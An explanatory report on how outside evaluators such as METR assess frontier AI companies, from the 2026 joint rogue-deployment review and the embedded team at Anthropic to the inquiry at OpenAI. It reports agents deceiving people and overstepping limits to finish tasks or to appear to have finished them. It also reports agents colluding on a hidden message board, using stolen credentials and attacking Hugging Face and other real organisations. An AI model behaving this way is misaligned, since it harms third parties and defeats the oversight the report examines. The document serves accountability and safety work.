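The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which confidential information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report.

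METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. "Means" covers the harmful actions agents could carry out, "motive" covers whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

The evidence on means was the most conventional. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one in which agents had to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR also used what the companies told it about their agents' everyday work. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents could finish some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. Agents did much worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement, stealth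 or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

Motive is harder to test. METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own evaluations, and rated each on how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had concealed. It also considered what behaviour the companies' training methods rewarded. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave. That seems sensible, because GPT-5.5 often showed signs of recognising alignment tests when Apollo evaluated it.

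To assess opportunity, METR examined whether the companies could notice an agent misbehaving. It found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which made it likely that monitoring this reasoning would work. Confidential details of the models' architecture supported this finding by showing that none of the four companies' best models could reason through many steps without writing them down. An outsider with only API access could not have established that. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, and for this it depended more on their word.

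METR's method differed at Anthropic, where some of the evidence about monitoring came from a METR researcher's stint inside the company. An Anthropic employee had initiated the stint separately, and METR had no equivalent from the other three companies. Around the same time, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools. The median respondent reported that the tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubts the size of the effect. METR lists the survey as separate research, so it is not evidence from inside the four companies.

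### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

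"Plausibly" is an imprecise term, and METR's summary gives no probability of a rogue deployment. Nor did METR report that one had happened. The evidence on motive is probably the easiest to dispute. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A sceptic could reasonably object that cheating on a task is very different from setting up a hidden operation. But an agent that ignores its limits to finish a task might also start unauthorised copies of itself to finish it, even if it had no wish for power.

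METR judged that agents could not withstand an active investigation or a determined shutdown, but this is less reassuring if a company has not noticed anything wrong. METR found that monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

### What the companies could remove

The companies could approve which of their own non-public evidence METR disclosed "but had no editorial control" over the report, according to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. For example, if a company had told METR in confidence about an agent that erased evidence of its mistakes, the company could have made METR omit the incident or remove the company's name, but it could not have made METR change its view of how agents behave.

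METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, and did not ask for their approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective call. It says the unmarked redactions included "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, but nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who want to check that judgement have less information than METR had.

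The companies also had influence beyond their contractual rights. METR needs good relations with them, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons matters more than leaving out those claims, which an editor might have cut anyway, because it withheld information that a regulator or customer would want.

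These terms were still better than METR's usual ones, and they did not immediately become the norm. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol the following month. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review, although Anthropic removed nothing.

### What a joint review adds, and whom it misses

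Because the four companies answered the same question about the same month, the public can compare them in ways that four system cards don't allow. In system cards, developers choose different tests and describe their safeguards in different terms, so a reader can't tell whether two companies have different problems or measured them differently. METR could apply one definition of a rogue deployment to all four companies and check whether a finding, such as the models' reliance on written reasoning, held for each of them. It could also combine incidents from all four, when no single company would have known about them all.

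Published evidence may also help the companies. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed safety information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. She argues that these documents rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a practice and see whether it works. She also wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that other scientists can judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly evaluator. The joint review only partly achieved this, since companies could anonymise or remove the details that a competitor or scientist would most need.

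Pooling the findings may make a company more willing to hand over embarrassing information, because the public report does not single it out, but it also reduces the pressure on the company to fix the problem. Readers learn that monitoring was "of variable quality" but not whose monitoring was poor.

Several major developers did not take part, including Amazon, xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. METR names Amazon as a partner in earlier pilots and lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and computing credits. It has evaluated DeepSeek's models only without the company's involvement. Companies with weak internal controls have the most to lose from a review like this, so the four volunteers may well have been better run than the companies that stayed out.

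METR also let any company exit silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw. If a fifth company with the worst monitoring had left at that stage, METR would have published a more reassuring report about the other four. There is no sign that this happened, but the exit rule would have kept the fifth company's participation secret.

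### How the review measures up on the six points

The review was strongest on publication, since no participant could veto the report or dictate its conclusions. It was less clearly strong on selection. METR chose the question and the method, but no law or public body appointed it, and it could review only companies that agreed to participate.

METR had unusually good access to internal models and company practices, which evaluators rarely see together. But the companies still decided how much to share, and METR wants clearer standards for what an assessor should receive.

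The terms METR describes did not require the companies to answer its findings in writing or change anything. The companies could comment on the draft, which gave METR a chance to respond to them.

METR's duties were mainly to protect the information it received and to be open about the limits of its work. Holding secrets from four competitors makes an evaluator an attractive target. METR published its approach to confidential information on 17 February, the day after the assessment period began. METR (2026) later disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The incidents support the developers' argument that outsiders should prove they can keep secrets before receiving them.

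The review's weakest point was that METR had little recourse if a company refused to share something. It could note the gap or do without the information. METR had nothing like the permit that gives a cooperating agency its leverage, and it describes no route for taking a dispute to a board or regulator. It acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### The August to October 2026 assessment

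METR tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. By 20 November, METR's index of risk assessments listed a second exercise, dated August to October, but no second report on all four companies. The dates match METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers one company and examines how much AI is speeding up its research.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use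 of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

The disclosure terms were more explicit this time. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the joint review, METR had left smaller omissions unmarked.

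Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

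That is a serious reason for redacting material, because a report on what accelerates AI research could help accelerate it. The reason also suits a company with competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped those competitors. METR conceded, Infobae reports, that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

METR could still publish criticism. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could not have discovered this from the public version alone.

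On 14 October, METR set out the terms it wants from developers in general. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR has also published guidance on how to assess alignment, control of internal agents and the acceleration of AI research. If enough developers agree to another joint review, it could assess all of them on these three topics.

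## METR's embedded team at Anthropic

Within a year, METR went from reviewing a single Anthropic document to having a team in the company's offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, and that it could not veto what they published. Anthropic granted all this by agreement, and two METR reviews published after the announcement were still subject to older, stricter terms.

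### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first document was about sabotage, the harm a model could do by working against the people who run it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic treated the report as practice for duties it might later have under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the report on 28 October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

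Besides the public text, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). It tried to mark each conclusion that drew on this non-public evidence, so readers could tell which parts of the review they could check themselves.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR (2026) received the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

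METR then assessed Anthropic's five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR (2026) found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and would have added "operational security" to the public-safety label. It thought that disclosing any of the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this judgment for some of the information in one passage. Readers still have to trust METR about passages they can't see, but that is better than relying on the company that removed them.

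METR (2026) assessed both the 11 February version of the report and a revision it received on 3 March, and published its opinion of each on 12 March. It also promised a further review if the final public text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could obtain a favourable review and then rewrite the report.

On 8 May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development. The section assesses the risk of a catastrophe if Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated this work. METR again published two reviews, because Anthropic planned to change the text. The disagreement was more serious this time. Even in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but a safety assessment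 is supposed to give people a reason to believe its conclusion, so inadequate support is a real fault.

### Three weeks on site

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. A reviewer can judge whether a company's account of its monitoring makes sense, but has to test the monitoring to know whether it works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, calls METR's work the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

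The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had missed, and some now have fixes. METR (2026) said none of them severely undermined the main claims of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

Under tight disclosure terms, Anthropic received a 26-page report, some METR staff received a redacted version, and the public received a short summary. Most people at METR therefore couldn't check their colleague's work. The arrangement was a one-off with only a tentative plan for a follow-up, and Anthropic had no obligation to invite anyone back.

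### Amodei's pledge and the dispute over publication

By September, Anthropic's models had attacked four real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the company signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently.

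Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader promise in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, an outside team would have "ongoing access", desks, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of the internal risk teams. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment soon afterwards.

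The negotiations that followed were harder. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the embedded teams at work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

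Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it usually redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

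These replies contradict the anonymous sources less than they appear to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's denial covered only approval of the full text, and a company that can remove anything confidential may not need to approve the rest. Reuters saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing a company's confidential information without its consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the company can block publication of most of an evaluator's evidence without a veto.

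It's unclear why Anthropic's position changed, or by how much. A source told Reuters that the company had become more open in the negotiations, CNA reported. METR published its preferred terms on 14 October, and Anthropic made its announcement the next day.

### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic's new system has three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Those in the third tier also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far.

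SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed review could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could prevent that by redacting the hazardous details. A general right to approve what SecureBio publishes would also let Anthropic block a finding that its safeguards were poor.

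According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators of frontier models to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic's first tier does not meet the company's own condition that evaluators be free to publish.

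METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. But Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

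Suppose METR concludes that Anthropic reviews alerts about its agents too slowly, and Anthropic redacts the supporting data. METR could publish the conclusion, explain that its main evidence was redacted, and call the redaction unjustified, though it could not restore the data. Readers would know that the two disagreed, but no third party would have the job of deciding who was right.

News reports name three sensitive categories, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but differ on how they are handled. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe them as grounds for redaction. A later CNA report says all three are off limits to METR. Infobae likewise reports that employees may not share them with the team, but can otherwise talk to its members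 as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

The difference matters because METR has read the material Anthropic redacts, but not the material it withholds from METR. In METR's joint review of four AI companies, its confidence in monitoring was based partly on confidential architectural details showing that the models had to write out long reasoning. If the embedded team can't see such details, it will have to take Anthropic's word on something METR could previously check.

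Anthropic has little financial leverage over METR. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and tokens. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic has more leverage through access, which donors cannot replace. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

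### Two reviews on older terms

On 20 October, five days after the announcement, METR published the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, which covers the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR had presumably agreed to the veto before the new terms existed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi says the review questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

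METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, together with its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the same broad right to redact both documents. McCandlish said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it.

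METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have stronger protection against theft by then and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, so both measures are due now if its models have already crossed the threshold.

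*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but readers would not have guessed from it that the company thought it might have passed the threshold.

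METR's access to unreleased models also changed the estimate of acceleration. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7 times. With newer internal models included, METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

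Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The estimates are too uncertain for her view to settle the question, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on who applies a threshold when the evidence falls almost exactly on it.

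Anthropic said its November redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason does not clearly fit any of the three categories in the October terms, unless the evidence concerned architecture. If the embedded team writes about the same subject, Anthropic will have to disclose more than it did in November, interpret one of the three categories loosely, or cite another category it had agreed on with METR in advance. Its choice would help show how narrow the categories are.

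### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before an embedded assessment begins. They apply these questions mainly to risks from a company's internal use of AI. The table compares their recommendations with what Anthropic is known to have offered METR.

| Question | Recommendation | Anthropic's terms for METR |
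|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, on a par with internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Roughly on a par with internal risk teams, with limits on three categories |
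| How long do they stay? | Continuously | "Ongoing access", in Amodei's pledge |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes | No known triggers, though METR may assess incidents |
| What terms govern the work? | Access, information security, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | Access and redaction categories set in advance; no known legal protection |
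| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | Whatever METR chooses, with narrow redactions; no known schedule |
| Where do unresolved concerns go? | To a named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | No known route |

The case for a continuous stay is that a company's internal systems change constantly. An evaluator might spend three weeks testing the monitoring thoroughly, and the company might then deploy a new model with wider permissions the following month. A fixed period also gives evaluators a reason to ignore a surprising finding that they can't finish investigating. But a continuous stay requires both sides to commit staff indefinitely. If a company can't support this, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews that last as long as the work requires, plus extra ones after serious incidents.

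A developer that chooses when reviews happen may invite evaluators when it expects good results. A regular timetable avoids this but gives the company time to prepare. Extra reviews after specified events, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, would focus attention where it's most needed, but often only the developer knows that such an event has happened. Unannounced visits would give the most realistic picture but would also be the most inconvenient. A team that is always on site avoids much of the timing problem, provided that it can decide what to look at each day.

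The paper recommends combining three sources of information so that evaluators can check each against the others. For instance, a policy may require staff to review every alert within a day, while the logs show a backlog and an engineer explains that nobody works on alerts at weekends. The paper also recommends that developers give evaluators anything else they ask for, or a specific reason for refusing. Anthropic's terms seem close to this in spirit, but they are based on parity with internal staff, so if Anthropic's own risk team can't see something, METR may not be able to see it either.

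The gap on escalation seems the most serious. METR's main way to pressure Anthropic is to publish, but a public report on an unfixed security flaw could help attackers. Suppose METR finds such a flaw and the responsible team wants to leave it until after a launch. METR could stay quiet or publish a vague warning that nobody outside the company could act on. A right to take the matter to the board would help here. The paper suggests Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, as one possible place to take such concerns. It also proposes that, once embedded assessments have matured, an appropriate government body hear particularly serious concerns that other mechanisms fail to resolve.

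The paper also calls for the developer to publish a written response that says which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan, and to report its progress periodically. Anthropic does respond to METR. It revised its risk reports, and McCandlish promised a further analysis of how fast the company is progressing and where it stands against its policy. But there is no sign that METR could require any of this.

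Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could reassure developers who fear embarrassment by letting them withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This would weaken the paper's other suggestions, because a company that disliked a report could cancel it, giving it an effective veto. The suggestion addresses a real problem, since voluntary assessments expose willing companies to criticism while those that refuse avoid it. Exit clauses would make more companies willing to start an assessment, but would also remove much of the reason to trust the published results.

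The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations, endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. The evaluators' public letter of September 2026 calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies, and protection from retaliation, according to The Indian Express. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

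Anthropic's terms for METR largely meet the first two conditions, although Anthropic makes the final decision on redactions. SecureBio's terms do not meet the first. Retaliation is harder to rule out, because Anthropic could respond to a damaging report by ending the arrangement or, less visibly, by answering questions slowly and giving the next interesting project to someone else. A contract could set a minimum term and limit the grounds for termination, but Anthropic has not announced either.

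### What resident inspectors have that METR lacks

Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. A US meat plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there.

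Day to day, these jobs may look a lot like METR's. The NRC's inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a power plant to give its resident inspectors office space and access equivalent to that of regular employees. The plant's owner must do this even if it objects to the inspectors' findings. The rule also prevents employees from warning their colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Anthropic, by contrast, gives METR employee-like access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

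The law also gives inspectors ways to get answers and force changes. Bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop. A meat plant can't operate without an inspector, whereas Anthropic could keep training models if METR's team left.

METR can tell the public what it found, which bank examiners generally can't do because their reports are confidential. Examiners don't need to, because their agency can act on the findings itself. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it depends on readers, customers and politicians to react to what it publishes. Redactions therefore do more damage to METR than secrecy does to bank examiners, whose agency sees the full evidence. The people METR hopes will act may see only its conclusion.

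An inspection can still be sound if it makes some concessions to the inspected party. States must consent to the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends to check their nuclear material, and may have representatives accompany them. Charnock and colleagues explain that the right of consent exists partly to protect industrial secrets. The AI companies' wish to have employees observe evaluators therefore has a respectable precedent. But an observer would probably undermine a confidential staff interview, because an employee is unlikely to criticise the company in front of one. METR asks for private interviews in its own terms.

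Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents. He contrasts them with the teams and rotating staff that examine large banks. He's right that METR can't look at everything, but it could still learn a lot by choosing a few important questions, as it did in its study of research acceleration, as long as it clearly reports what it didn't examine.

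Long-term inspectors also risk capture, in which they gradually come to see things as the company does. Even without bribery, someone who has lunch with the same engineers for three years will probably find it harder to accuse them of carelessness, and may start to regard an odd practice as normal. Rotation limits this by moving inspectors to another site before they become too attached, and the NRC restricts how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. A newcomer may also question things that a predecessor had stopped noticing.

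Rotating the embedded evaluators would be difficult because a new METR employee would have to learn Anthropic's systems from the beginning, and few people have the skills to take over. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who are not embedded at the company periodically review the findings of those who are. This would be easier than rotation and would preserve the team's knowledge, but the reviewers would need to see the evidence, and most of METR's staff could not have done such a review after the March stay.

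Cooling-off rules limit where inspectors can work next. For a year after leaving, certain senior US bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised. The delay makes it harder to exchange leniency for a better-paid job, which reduces the temptation to do so but doesn't remove it. The temptation is probably strong in AI, where companies can pay far more than non-profits and want people with the same skills.

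AI companies worry more about evaluators leaving for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods mainly as protection for intellectual property, and note that evaluators bound by one could pose less risk to it than employees, who may be free to join a rival at once. An evaluator who can't join a competitor but can join Anthropic has even more reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A rule meant to protect independence would also have to restrict moves to the company being assessed.

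The proposal to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but it has a similar drawback. It would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and could prevent comparisons like those in METR's joint review. A narrower version would apply only to individuals, so METR could still send different people to different companies.

Anthropic has promised to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, by 15 December 2026. Public funding would help evaluators that have less money than METR, but METR would benefit more from a legal right to remain embedded.

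## Outside assessors at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Hugging Face locked the last of them out on 13 July.

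OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. Unlike METR's role at Anthropic, theirs began only after the harm, when OpenAI held all the evidence and was under public pressure to explain itself.

### Six days on site

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They arrived on the evening of 29 July. The day before, METR had published its view of what such an outside investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

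OpenAI's terms were narrower. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from the last week of that period. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' subsequent break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to fix the problems.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, six days in all. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they worked until ten at night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask staff for each dataset. They also couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it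 had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to researchers. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%.

Within those limits, OpenAI was helpful. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. It also gave the team about $400,000 in computing credits. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent and noted that OpenAI had given them access while its staff were still working out what had happened.

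The extra days made a large difference to the team's data. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of a break-in. A sample chosen that way can show how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not how many saw the message board and stayed out of the attack. After the team pointed out that its data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they broke into anything.

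On the last visit, the team also corrected a basic misunderstanding about "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in messages on the board. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, and an agent with that name had been assigning work to hundreds of others. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the team might have missed the most important organiser on the board.

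### How the limits affected the findings

The restriction on dates weakened even the findings about the week the team could study. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely, but couldn't rule it out because they had no transcripts from the days when the agents held those rights.

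The terms also left the causes of the attack largely unexplained. One OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on a message board, but investigating this was out of scope. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The report therefore describes in detail how the agents reasoned once they found one another, but explains much less about why OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way, which was the central question in METR's July proposal.

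The investigators said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. It missed a large amount of data in one early draft, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, the team could not rule out that it was lying to them. They caught no lies, but said they were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand.

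OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. The team also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They admitted that in some judgement calls they had considered whether other companies would invite investigators in future, but they stood by their substantive claims.

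The narrow scope was probably the most serious of these limits, because readers can allow for a redaction that the investigators have described, but nobody outside OpenAI examined the later break-in. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that the excluded period was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

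A company can reasonably object to giving outsiders unlimited scope during an emergency, because its engineers are busy containing the damage and some of the evidence may describe security holes that are still open. These are reasons to delay access or restrict publication, but they don't explain why the investigators could never examine the break-in at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who left OpenAI in 2021, argued that outsiders examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. After a US plane crash, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates under its own legal powers and doesn't need the airline's invitation.

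An advance agreement could also protect evidence. On 6 July, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system agents had used to communicate, which erased the messages on it. There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding anything, since the attack hadn't happened yet. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and had OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from the following days. A standing rule to copy records before wiping them would have let the investigators check the erased messages.

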